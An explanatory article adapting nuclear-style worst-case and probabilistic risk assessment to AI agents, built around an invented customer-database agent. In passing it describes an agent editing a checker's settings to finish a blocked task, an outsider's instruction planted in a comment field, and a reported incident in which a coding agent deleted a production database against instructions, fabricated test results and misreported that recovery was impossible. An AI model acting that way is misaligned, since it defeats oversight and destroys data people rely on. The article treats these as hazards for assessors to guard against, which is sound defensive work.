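# Worst-case assumptions in risk assessments of AI agents: error rates, late human intervention and spreading failures

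## What a worst-case assumption is and why assessments of AI agents need one

A worst-case assumption is the most unfavourable value that an assessor considers possible for something nobody has measured well. An assessor who does not know how quickly a company's staff would halt a malfunctioning program may assume, for example, that nobody halts it, and work out what damage follows. Engineers have reasoned this way about nuclear reactors since the 1940s. The same reasoning is useful for AI agents, because companies start using them before anyone has good figures for how often they fail.

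An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line, a payment service or a database connection. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its customer database. The agent merges duplicate records, corrects addresses and deletes accounts that customers have closed, and it runs for hours without anyone checking each change. If it treats every account with no orders this year as closed, it will delete the accounts of people who are still customers.

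The company's managers need a risk assessment to decide whether to let the agent run, how much access to give it, and which protections (automated checks, a person who can halt it, backups) to pay for. The usual definition of risk, which John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan gave in 1981, consists of three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). For the database agent, the consequence may be an afternoon restoring a backup, or the permanent loss of the company's records. The harm may also extend far beyond the company, since many organisations can run the same model with similar permissions. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* of effects that cascade across interconnected infrastructure.

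Three inputs tend to matter most in a risk assessment of an agent. The first is the error rate, which is the probability of a specified error per action, per task or per run. The second is whether people notice the trouble, understand it and stop the agent in time to help. The third is the order in which things fail. The same error can do different amounts of harm depending on the second and third inputs. Suppose the agent damages records on Monday afternoon, and at midnight the company copies the database over its only backup. An employee who notices the damage at six that evening can restore the records from the backup, but by nine the next morning the backup contains the same damage.

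A rough formula shows why these inputs matter so much:

expected losses per year = tasks per year × probability of the error per task × probability that nobody stops it in time × probability that the remaining protections then fail too

Each probability has to be conditional on everything to its left having already gone wrong. The company can count its tasks and use the database's value to the company to set an upper limit on a single loss, but it usually has no comparable record for the three probabilities. Because the terms are multiplied, a tenfold error in one probability changes the result tenfold, and tenfold errors in all three, in the same direction, change it a thousandfold.

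### Best estimate, conservative assumption, worst case

Everyone who has caught a plane has chosen between these. Say a traveller's gate closes at 10:00. The train usually takes 45 minutes and the security queue 15, so her best estimate is 60 minutes and she would leave at 9:00. A best estimate is the value an assessor thinks most likely or expects on average, with no margin added. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2013 glossary of risk terms, describes best-estimate inputs as the most realistic ones available, biased neither by conservatism nor by optimism. If 60 minutes is the middle of her past journeys, she will miss about half her flights. (The average may be longer than the typical trip, since a delay can run to hours and nobody arrives hours early. An assessor has to state which of the two is meant.)

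Now she looks at her last twenty trips. The slowest train took 65 minutes and the longest queue 35, so she allows 100 minutes and leaves at 8:20. This is a conservative assumption, meaning a value on the unfavourable side of the evidence, chosen so that the result is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the Safety Case Forum's guide for the British nuclear industry, describes conservatism as "being on the safe side" and gives the example of estimating a radiation dose higher than the best estimate. If the slowest train and the longest queue fell on different days, the traveller's 100 minutes is longer than any of her twenty trips took.

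For a worst case, she supposes that the railway cancels her train, that the next one leaves an hour later and is as slow as the slowest, and that the queue takes 90 minutes. That adds up to 215 minutes, so she leaves at 6:25. A strike would be worse, since it could close the line all day. Then no departure that morning would be early enough, and she would need a hotel room beside the airport. A worst-case assumption therefore always includes a judgement about what to treat as possible, and two careful people can judge this differently.

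Whether an assumption is cautious depends on the question. Assuming that the database agent works slowly is cautious if the managers want to know whether it will finish by Monday, but optimistic if they want to know whether staff can stop it in time.

For the human response time, a best estimate might be the average in drills during office hours, and a conservative value might be the slowest drill plus a margin for nights and weekends. The worst case is that nobody intervenes. If the losses would be tolerable even then, managers can approve the agent without knowing how fast their staff react. If the losses would be intolerable, this shows only that the decision depends on the human response, not that the agent is dangerous, and somebody should either measure that response or add a protection that works without it. Leaving late intervention out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming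 that staff always arrive on time.

### From fixed bad cases to probabilities

Early reactor designers could not calculate how likely an accident was, so they chose bad cases and designed against them. They called these maximum credible accidents, and later design-basis accidents. As Bartel explains, they counted loss of the plant's outside power supply as credible, but not a meteor strike. Experts also used distance to make up for what they didn't know. In the late 1940s a US advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live within a radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, which gives five miles for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts. The committee defended the rule by citing how little was known. The rule soon proved unworkable because the circles extended beyond the borders of even Hanford, the large, isolated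 site in Washington state where the government made plutonium.

This approach, which engineers call deterministic, shows whether a design holds in a given bad case, but not how often that case comes up. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a reactor that lost its coolant, its emergency cooling and its containment together could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, called the probability exceedingly low and conceded that nobody would ever know it exactly. When the commission sought probabilities for an update in the 1960s, one estimate was no more than one major accident in 500 years of operation, while another ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand trillion per year. The commission's staff judged the estimates useless,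 and the update stayed unpublished.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large attempt to estimate how likely serious reactor accidents were. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of some four million dollars. His team combined event trees, diagrams that work forwards from a first failure, with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes. They had no record of serious accidents to count, so they used data on pumps, pipes and valves and on the mistakes of operators and maintenance crews to estimate how often the whole plant would fail. The largest accident in the study would kill 3,300 people, close to Brookhaven's figure, but the study also estimated its frequency, at about one in a billion per plant per year.

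The results give a good reason not to rely on chosen bad cases alone. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that Wellock describes as the accepted wisdom among regulators. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and several systems failing from one shared cause. The fixed bad case that designers had built their defences against, a large pipe rupture, contributed comparatively little and had drawn attention away from these larger risks.

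Using probabilities also caused problems. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had included every accident sequence. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method but concluded that the team had considerably understated their uncertainties, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in the kind of accident the study had singled out, a small leak made worse by mechanical faults and human mistakes.

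According to D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, analysts of reactor accidents first used conservative models with conservative inputs, mostly because computers were weak and data were scarce. As experiments supplied more data, many countries switched to more realistic best estimates and evaluated the uncertainty explicitly.

### Why agents are harder than pumps and valves

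Rasmussen's method depended on analysing a plant component by component. Wisakanto and colleagues make the same point with an electricity grid, where an analyst can list the generators, transformers and breakers, note how they connect, and combine their known failure rates. Nobody can yet do this with a neural network. It has no part whose job is to recognise a closed account and whose failure rate an engineer could look up.

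The tasks are also open-ended. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That works for equipment with a known operating range, such as a valve, which can stick open, stick shut or leak. But an agent with write access to a database can do anything the database permits, in any order, including things no one thought to forbid. Jackson and colleagues write mainly about catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and some forms of loss of control, but this point also applies to an office database.

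They add that language models can fail in ways that mask the error. A wrongly merged customer record looks just like a correctly merged one, and the agent may report that the job is complete. Reactors can have this problem too. At Three Mile Island, the control panel showed a relief valve as closed while it was open. But the reactor's operators also had temperature and pressure readings that contradicted the panel, while the company may have no independent check unless it builds one.

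Failure rates can also change over time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in its glossary that analysts typically model a component in the middle of its life, when its failure rate is roughly constant. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors of AI systems can't rely on such stability, because fine-tuning and new releases change how the systems make decisions. They compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. That comparison goes too far for many agents in use, because the model's weights don't change while the company stays on one fixed version. But an error rate measured on one version is weak evidence about the next, and the same version may behave differently once somebody changes its instructions or tools.

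Speed makes all of this worse. An agent that sends a database command every two seconds gets through 300 in ten minutes. A person who needs fifteen seconds to check each one would take an hour and a quarter to check them all, and by then the agent would have sent nearly two thousand more.

Jackson and colleagues find problems with each source an assessor could use to get better numbers. Benchmarks indicate whether a system has a capability but provide little information about how often its use would do harm. Incidents are reported selectively, and the reports often leave out technical detail. Experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to calibrate against. Most current models of AI risk also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form forty-five, so the number of possible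 links grows quickly.

Wisakanto and colleagues respond by recommending that assessors place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, each an order of magnitude wide, instead of claiming exact probabilities. The two papers are not fully independent, since Anna Katariina Wisakanto is an author of both. Neither group has accident statistics for agents against which to test its method. The advice still fits the available evidence, but if that evidence supports nothing narrower than "between one task in a hundred and one in a thousand", the assessor has to decide which end of the band to use in the calculation.

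## Defining the loss and deciding which protections count

An error rate is of little use until the assessor has settled which error it counts and what loss that error could cause. "One task in a hundred goes wrong" might refer to misspelt street names or to erased customers. A worst-case analysis deals with this first. It needs no probabilities, and it has six steps:

1. Name the loss, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
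2. Draw the system's boundary, so that everyone knows which programs, data and people the analysis covers.
3. List the initiating events, the first failures in any sequence that can end in the loss.
4. List the protections.
5. Decide which protections to credit, that is, to count as working.
6. Follow each initiating event with only the credited protections in place, and see whether the loss still happens.

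Most of the rules for carrying out these steps come from reactor design, particularly from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-2, Rev. 1, 2019). The agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards that many countries adopt in their regulations. The guide does not cover AI, so an assessor of agents has to apply it by analogy, and the analogy does not always hold.

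### An invented example

The database agent and all its numbers are invented. It makes 200 changes a day, and a single change can affect anywhere from one record to 40,000. The company has three protections. An automated checker inspects each change before the database carries it out and blocks any that break its rules. An on-call engineer can halt the agent and recover deleted records, which the database holds for 30 minutes before erasing. At midnight, the company overwrites the previous night's backup with a copy of the whole database, apart from the records on hold.

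The loss is an unrecoverable deletion, meaning that the agent deletes a record the company still needs and no copy remains to restore it from. A wrong address does not count, nor does a deletion that staff can reverse in an afternoon. A bad merge can count, because merging two different customers who share a name removes one of them. The IAEA accepts safety criteria based on consequences, such as radiation doses, as well as criteria based on the barriers that contain the radioactive material. For the database, the equivalent of a barrier is a good copy of each record. Staff can check for a copy much more easily than they can work out how many customers left because of a mistake.

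The system's boundary should cover everything the agent can change and everything the protections rely on. Here that includes the billing system, the backup storage, the engineer's phone and the company's login service, none of which would appear in a diagram of the agent and its database.

The analysis also needs an end point. In the 2009 edition of its guide, the IAEA told analysts to follow each accident until the plant reaches a safe and stable state, and to define that state. Here, the sequence ends safely only when the records are back and somebody has checked them. Halting the agent is not enough, because the records on hold will still disappear when their 30 minutes run out.

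### Finding what can start the loss

For a reactor, the list of initiating events has to cover equipment that fails, partly fails or starts when it should not, mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, and damage from hazards such as fires and earthquakes. The IAEA recommends building the list from structured reviews, operating experience and the lists for similar plants. For the database, the list might include an employee giving the agent wider permissions than it needs, a search tool returning half a list, or the agent following an instruction that an outsider typed into a customer's comment field.

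Unlike assessors of industrial plants, assessors of AI agents have no long record of similar systems to draw on. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore propose aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which starts from the AI system's characteristics rather than a handful of well-known scenarios. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the method has four categories of aspect: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about a field), affordances (what its tools and permissions let it do) and impact domains (where the harm falls). The assessor asks how each aspect could be a bottleneck, how it combines with others, and what harm could follow from the system being either good or bad at something. The assessor then traces forwards from each aspect to the harm and backwards from the harm to the aspects behind it.

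One hazard in the database example, traced forwards from the agent to the harm, might look like this. The agent has the capability to write a query that finds every account with no orders this year, and it has an affordance, permission to delete accounts. It lacks the domain knowledge that customers on three-year prepaid contracts place no orders. It could therefore delete all the prepaid customers in one change, which would damage the company's records and deprive those customers of a service they have paid for. An agent that could only handle one record at a time would do the same damage more slowly, so the hazard depends on the agent's competence as well as its ignorance.

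The assessor works backwards from the unrecoverable deletion and asks how every copy could have disappeared. The nightly copy could have replaced the last good backup. The agent could also have reached the backups, because its login opens the folder where they are kept. Nobody meant to grant that access, and the assessor would probably have missed it in the forward trace, because tidying customer records has nothing to do with backups.

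Both chains depend on the agent having permission to delete accounts. If it can only mark accounts for deletion and a person deletes them, neither chain can start. The IAEA lets designers treat a sequence of events as "practically eliminated" if it is physically impossible, or if they can say with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Removing a permission is about as close to physical impossibility as software can get, and it often takes less work than adding another protection.

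The categories do not prove that the list is complete, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can offer complete guarantees. They designed their method for general-purpose systems and harm to society as a whole, so parts of it will be more than an office database needs. It is mainly useful here for making the assessor look at permissions and missing knowledge that nobody has yet connected with an accident.

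The list gets longer if the company uses several agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for Australia's Gradient Institute, argue that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. They describe six ways in which agents within one organisation can fail together:

- One agent's errors spread to the others and grow.
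- Messages between agents get lost or misread, or the agents go round in conversational loops.
- Agents that share similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents endorse each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or is trying to do.
- Agents pursue goals that are sensible one by one but give a poor result overall.

Suppose a marketing agent marks inactive customers as "closed" so that they stop receiving newsletters, and a database agent then deletes their accounts because they are marked closed. Both agents did their jobs, so an assessor who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues deal mainly with unreliable agents, not deceptive ones, and do not estimate how severe the failures would be. An assessor can use their six failure modes to look for initiating events, but still has to work out the risk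 of each.

A long list of events takes a lot of work to analyse, so reactor analysts group events that threaten the same barriers and need the same protections. They then analyse a bounding case for each group, the one hardest to survive. An assessor may need more than one such case for an agent. Deleting the entire customer table is the largest mistake the agent could make, but the company's website would stop working and everyone would know within minutes. Deleting one customer who seldom logs in is the smallest, but people might not notice for weeks. The first mistake tests the engineer most and the second tests the backup most, so the assessor needs to analyse both. The IAEA likewise asks for bounding cases that together present the greatest challenge to each criterion.

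### When to credit a protection

The assessor starts by crediting nothing, and adds a protection only if it meets four conditions.

**A protection must be independent of what failed.** Otherwise the failure that makes it necessary also disables it. The IAEA treats knock-on failures as part of the initiating event, so if part of the electrical supply fails, analysts assume that everything it powers is out of action. They also don't count on the plant's ordinary control systems to limit an accident, but do assume that those systems start up if this would make things worse. An assessor can apply the same rule to an agent. The assessor doesn't count on the agent's instruction to double-check its work, because the agent itself has failed, but does assume that its automatic retry works, because it would send a wrong deletion again.

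**The protection must act in time.** A protection that works after the last copy is gone does not prevent the loss. The IAEA counts human actions only after a conservatively chosen delay, for example 30 minutes for actions in the control room. Analysts also have to show that staff could carry out the action, given their training, written procedures and the information in front of them.

**A protection counts only if someone has tested it.** A broken backup looks the same as a working one until someone tries to restore from it. Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, explain that safety systems must usually work despite failures that nobody can detect, including those in untested components. Designers therefore assume that any untested component may already be broken.

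**The protection must be beyond the agent's reach.** Under the nearest nuclear rule, analysts credit only equipment that can withstand the hazard or is sheltered from it, so a pump in a flooded room does not count. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can find and exploit ways to fail that its designers never knew about. The agent need not be hostile to do this. If a checker blocks its task and it can edit the checker's settings, it may edit them simply to finish the task. The assessor should therefore assume that the agent may do anything its login permits, however unlikely that seems. This is stricter than the nuclear rule, and the reactor analogy helps least here because a flood cannot search for ways to disable a pump.

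### The checker, the engineer and the backup

Suppose the checker allows a deletion only if the record's status is "closed". The agent cannot change the checker's code, but it can edit the status. If it wrongly marks an account as closed and then deletes it, both changes pass, so the checker fails the condition on reach. The company can fix this by having the checker consult the billing system, which the agent cannot edit. If the checker were a second language model, the main worry would be independence, since a similar model might misread "closed" in the same way or accept the agent's explanation.

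The checker meets the timing condition because it works before a change takes effect, but only if the database blocks all changes while the checker is down. If the database allows changes during an outage so that work can continue, the assessor can't credit the checker for that period. Tests of the checker should include plausible wrong deletions, such as deleting the prepaid customers, as well as attempts to delete everything.

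Whether the engineer counts as a protection depends on what alerts her. If the checker sends the alarm, she will never hear about the deletions it misses, which are the only ones the company needs her to catch. She needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the checker. For example, the company could install a monitor that reads the website's login records and pages her whenever the agent deletes a customer who has logged in during the past month. The monitor won't page her about customers who haven't logged in during that time, so the assessor gives her no credit for catching those deletions.

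She must also be able to cut off the agent's access to the database, because a message telling it to stop works only if it obeys. The agent itself must not be able to empty the holding area. Whether 30 minutes is long enough depends on how fast she responds at three in the morning, so she earns no credit either until the company has run drills.

The backup in its original form gets no credit. The IAEA has analysts assume that the initiating event happens at an unfavourable time, which for this backup is just before midnight. If the agent deletes a customer's record at 23:50, ten minutes later the company replaces its last good copy with one that lacks the record. The engineer still has twenty minutes at that point, but the backup can no longer restore the record.

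Keeping each nightly copy for two weeks protects against deletions that someone notices within that time. It doesn't protect the record of a customer who signed up this morning, because no copy contains that record yet. The backup storage also needs a login that the agent does not have, and somebody has to test the backup by restoring a copy and comparing the records, because a "backup completed" message doesn't show that the data can be recovered.

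### Assuming that one more thing fails

Even a protection that meets all four conditions will sometimes fail. Nuclear engineers allow for this with the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work despite any single failure. The analyst assumes the initiating event, every failure it causes, and the one further failure that would do the most harm. In the 2009 edition of its guide, the IAEA defined a single failure as one that stops a system or component from performing its safety function, plus any failures that result from it. The US design rules in *10 CFR 50 App A* apply the same idea to a reactor's on-site electricity supply, which must have enough independence, redundancy and testability to work despite a single failure.

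In the database example, the agent sends a wrong deletion and the assessor removes one protection at a time. In one run the checker lets the deletion through, in another the engineer's phone is dead, and in a third the backup is corrupt. If the company has made the repairs described above and all three protections have earned credit, two remain in each run and the loss does not happen. If only the backup had earned credit, the system would fail the criterion. A protection that acts at the wrong moment also counts as having failed, as Basic and Vrbanic note, citing the IAEA's design requirements. For example, a restore that starts by accident could overwrite a day of good records.

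Removing something that the protections share is more revealing. Suppose the engineer needs the company's login service to halt the agent, the checker needs it to reach the billing system, and the staff need it to restore backups. One outage of that service then disables all three protections, and the criterion treats this as a single failure because the three failures follow from the outage. An emergency account that works without the login service would help. Common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several protections, can also come from outside the system, such as from a fire, and they need separate treatment in the calculation.

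The analyst has to limit how many extra failures to assume, because every system fails if all its protections fail. The IAEA pointed out in 2009 that each additional independent failure makes a sequence much less frequent. That is a good reason to assume only one extra failure when the components are well-maintained valves that rarely stick, but a weaker one when the protections are a checker that may miss a sizeable share of plausible mistakes and an engineer who may be asleep, since both could easily fail on the same night. An agent that passes the single-failure test has no single weak point, but the test does not measure how often two protections fail together.

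### Four ways to combine caution and realism

Besides the protections, the assessor has to choose starting conditions and some model of how events unfold. The IAEA distinguishes four options, according to which of these choices are conservative and which are best estimates:

| What the analyst chooses | 1. Conservative | 2. Combined | 3. Best estimate plus uncertainty | 4. Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
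| Computer model of the plant | Conservative | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |
| Which safety systems work | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Best estimate |
| Starting conditions | Conservative | Conservative | A mix of best estimates and unfavourable values | Best estimate |

In 2009 the IAEA called the fourth option "risk informed", and analysts were to derive the availability of safety systems from a probabilistic analysis. In its current guide the IAEA calls the option "realistic", meaning that analysts use best estimates throughout and do not calculate the uncertainty. The IAEA considers only the first three options conservative and does not accept the fourth for design-basis accidents.

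In all three conservative options, analysts make pessimistic assumptions about which safety systems will work. They gain realism from better models and better data on starting conditions. With best estimate plus uncertainty, they vary the inputs together and look at the spread of results, because they consider it very unlikely that all the inputs will take their worst values at once. Typically, at least 95% of the results must stay within the limit, at a 95% confidence level.

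For an agent, a company rarely has the data for that. The IAEA no longer recommends the fully conservative option except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited, as they are for agents today. In practice, reactor analysts use best estimates where they have plenty of data and conservative values where they don't. Likewise, the company can take the 200 changes a day from its logs, but it should use a conservative error rate until it has tested the agent properly. In 2009 the IAEA also recommended a simple conservative analysis where the result is far inside the limit, and a more realistic one that accounts for uncertainties where the result is close to it.

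Combining cautious values can also backfire, because their effects may cancel out. Suppose the assessor assumes that the agent deletes records faster than it really does. This seems cautious because more records disappear per minute, but the monitor also pages the engineer sooner. The IAEA therefore advises analysts to vary the inputs and check that the values they chose do give the worse result. They can leave out combinations that could never occur.

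### Keeping a register of assumptions

By this stage the assessor has made dozens of choices, and most of them will be invisible in the final answer. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that when an assumption about a system's behaviour or its protections fails, the whole assessment may become invalid, and that current assessments of AI often do not document their assumptions. A register is a simple remedy. For each assumption it records the value, the evidence, the direction of caution and what would change it. Part of the register for the database might look like this:

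| Assumption | Value | Evidence | Direction of caution | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per day | 200 | Three months of logs | Higher | A new task for the agent |
| What the agent can alter | Everything its login permits | List of permissions | Wider | Any new permission or tool |
| Engineer halts the agent in time | No credit | None yet | Slower | Drills, including some at night |
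| Backup restores a deleted record | Credit for two weeks, except for records created since midnight | One successful restore | Shorter period | A failed restore or new storage |

Writing "none" in the evidence column keeps people from mistaking a guess for a fact as they copy the figure from one document to the next. The direction of caution lets a later reader see whether a correction makes the result better or worse. If the agent turns out to make 150 changes a day, the estimate of yearly losses was too high and nobody needs to act, but if it makes 600, the estimate was too low and somebody does need to act.

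The last column records when the company should reopen the assessment. The IAEA asks plants to review their initiating events periodically throughout their lifetime, but an agent can change far more often than a reactor, so a fixed date is not enough. Somebody should also check which lines of the register no longer hold after any new model version, rewritten instruction or added permission.

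## Choosing an error rate for the agent

An assessor only needs an error rate for the errors that can start the loss. In the database example, these are changes that remove a record the company still needs, through a wrong deletion or a bad merge. Call them destructive errors. (A destructive error is not yet the loss, because the checker, the engineer or the backup may still save the record.)

An overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish destructive errors from harmless ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes documents.

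### Per change, per task or per day

Suppose the agent makes a destructive error in 0.1% of its changes, and that each change is independent of the others. If p is the probability of an error per action, the agent gets through n actions without an error with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

probability of at least one error in n actions = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a 0.1% chance of making a destructive error per change has a 2% chance of making at least one in a task of 20 changes. The chance rises to 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, over a day's 200 changes, and to 63% over five days. If the agent does ten such tasks a day, a manager who mistakes the 0.1% for a rate per task will expect one destructive error every hundred days, when the agent actually makes one every five days on average.

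The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.1% = 0.2 a day. This is slightly higher than the 18% probability of at least one error because the agent makes two or more errors on some days. An assessor should use the expected number to estimate yearly losses, and the probability to work out how likely a day without errors is.

### When the tests show no errors

Suppose the company runs the agent on a copy of the database, compares 1,000 changes with answers that staff worked out beforehand, and finds no destructive errors. The true error rate could be zero or one in 10,000, since an agent with the higher rate would usually make 1,000 changes without an error. The assessor has to work out how high the rate could be before a test with no errors becomes unlikely.

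Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n after n trials without an error. For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3% per change, or 0.6 expected errors a day at 200 changes a day. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without an error, which is different from saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

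The upper bound is a conservative assumption, and the assessor also needs a best estimate to compare it with. Dividing zero errors by 1,000 trials gives zero, which would make the expected losses zero too, whatever the other inputs were. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to the record. That gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05% per change, which is 0.1 expected errors a day. Adding a whole failure and a whole success is also an accepted convention and gives about twice that rate, so when no failures have been observed, the best estimate depends partly on which convention the assessor chooses.

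| Clean trials | 95% upper bound per change | Errors a day at the upper bound | Errors a day at the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

Supporting the claim in the last row, one destructive error in 100,000 changes or about one every 500 days, would take 300,000 trials. An agent that sends a command every two seconds could finish them in a week. The hard part is preparing that many different trials with known right answers. They need to be different because running the same 1,000 trials 300 times would mostly show that the agent can handle those 1,000.

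If the agent makes one destructive error in the 1,000 trials, the upper bound rises to about 0.47% and the best estimate to 0.15%. If the company then finds the cause and rewrites the instructions, it needs new trials to test the repaired agent fairly. It can't count the other 999 trials as clean, since those tested the old instructions, and it chose the new ones because they fixed a failure it already knew about.

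A single rate can also hide how uncertain the error rate is for the most dangerous changes. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 trials were bulk changes, which affect thousands of records at once. The upper bound on the error rate for bulk changes is then about 6%, twenty times the overall figure, because the other 950 trials provide little evidence about how the agent handles them. The assessor could ask for more bulk-change trials, or the company could stop the agent from making bulk changes.

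### When errors come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that every trial is independent and has the same chance of failing, which may not be true of agents. If the agent wrongly concludes at nine in the morning that prepaid customers have left, it may act on that conclusion all day.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's past errors help predict its next ones. Their first dataset came from coding agents working on five software projects. They kept 163 sessions and set aside 78 sessions with 52 errors for testing. They labelled two kinds of error: invalid actions and false statements about the project. In one session, the agent tried to open a script in the wrong place, and three minutes later reported that a setup step was missing although it had already seen it in the code.

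They then compared two statistical models. One predicted errors from the context, such as how long the session had lasted. The other used the same context but also raised the predicted error rate after each error and let it fall again over the following minutes, much as seismologists model aftershocks. On the test sessions, the second model predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 units of log likelihood, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. This gain makes the recorded timings about 23,000 times as probable overall, an average factor of about 1.2 for each of the 52 errors. When the models also predicted the kind of error, the gain was 15.3, with an interval from 6.1 to 25.2.

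The second dataset had 950 benchmark runs by 12 models. It lacked timestamps, so Yan and colleagues predicted whether each decision would fail. Using past failures improved the predictions by 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0. Failures also appear clustered in the raw counts. The agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions, or 3%, and a run had about nine or ten decisions. If failures were independent and equally likely at every decision, roughly 240 runs would contain at least one, but only 159 did. Some of that difference must come from hard tasks and weak models, which produce clusters even if no error causes another.

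Yan and colleagues call their analyses exploratory, and there are good reasons to be cautious. Their labels for the coding sessions are provisional, and they left out sessions they could not label completely. Only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error. On an earlier, smaller test set of 26 sessions, the 95% intervals for both gains included zero. They had already seen those results when they chose the larger test set, and their intervals don't allow for this. The errors in the benchmark were technical failures, such as a command with a required part missing, and most were not destructive.

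A controlled experiment gives better evidence that one error can cause another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth step without a mistake.

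To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at step 100. Very large models could keep almost perfect accuracy when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell when it contained errors. Telling models to check their earlier answers didn't reliably help.

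The effect was absent in the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, whose accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing the earlier reasoning from the history may have helped. Many agents now use reasoning models, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the effect is always present. Adding up numbers is also much simpler than tidying a database. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked similar, but they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

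The 1,000 clean trials are weaker evidence if errors cluster. Suppose the company ran them in 20 sessions of 50 changes, and that one early mistake can spoil the rest of a session. The assessor then has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is 14% per session. At four sessions a day, that allows 0.56 spoiled sessions a day. This is close to the earlier figure of 0.6 errors a day, but each spoiled session could contain dozens of destructive errors. With clustering, the company will have more days without errors, but more damage on the days when they occur.

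The company can test for this by running some trials in sessions as long as the real ones and planting a mistake early in others. It can also start a fresh session for every task. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, showing a model only its most recent steps made it more accurate over long runs, but this works only if the agent doesn't need the earlier steps. Errors can still remain after a restart if the agent has written them into the database or passed them to another agent.

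An early, harmless error can also be a warning. Yan and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had already made up data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. One incident can't show how often this happens, but an assessor who counts only destructive errors should keep a record of the others.

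### What published tests of agents measure

A company with no tests of its own may want to use an error rate from published tests. Rabanser and colleagues' study is one of the closest to the database example. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state.

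They ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. They then calculated twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of outcome, they calculated (2s − 1)² for each task, where s is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

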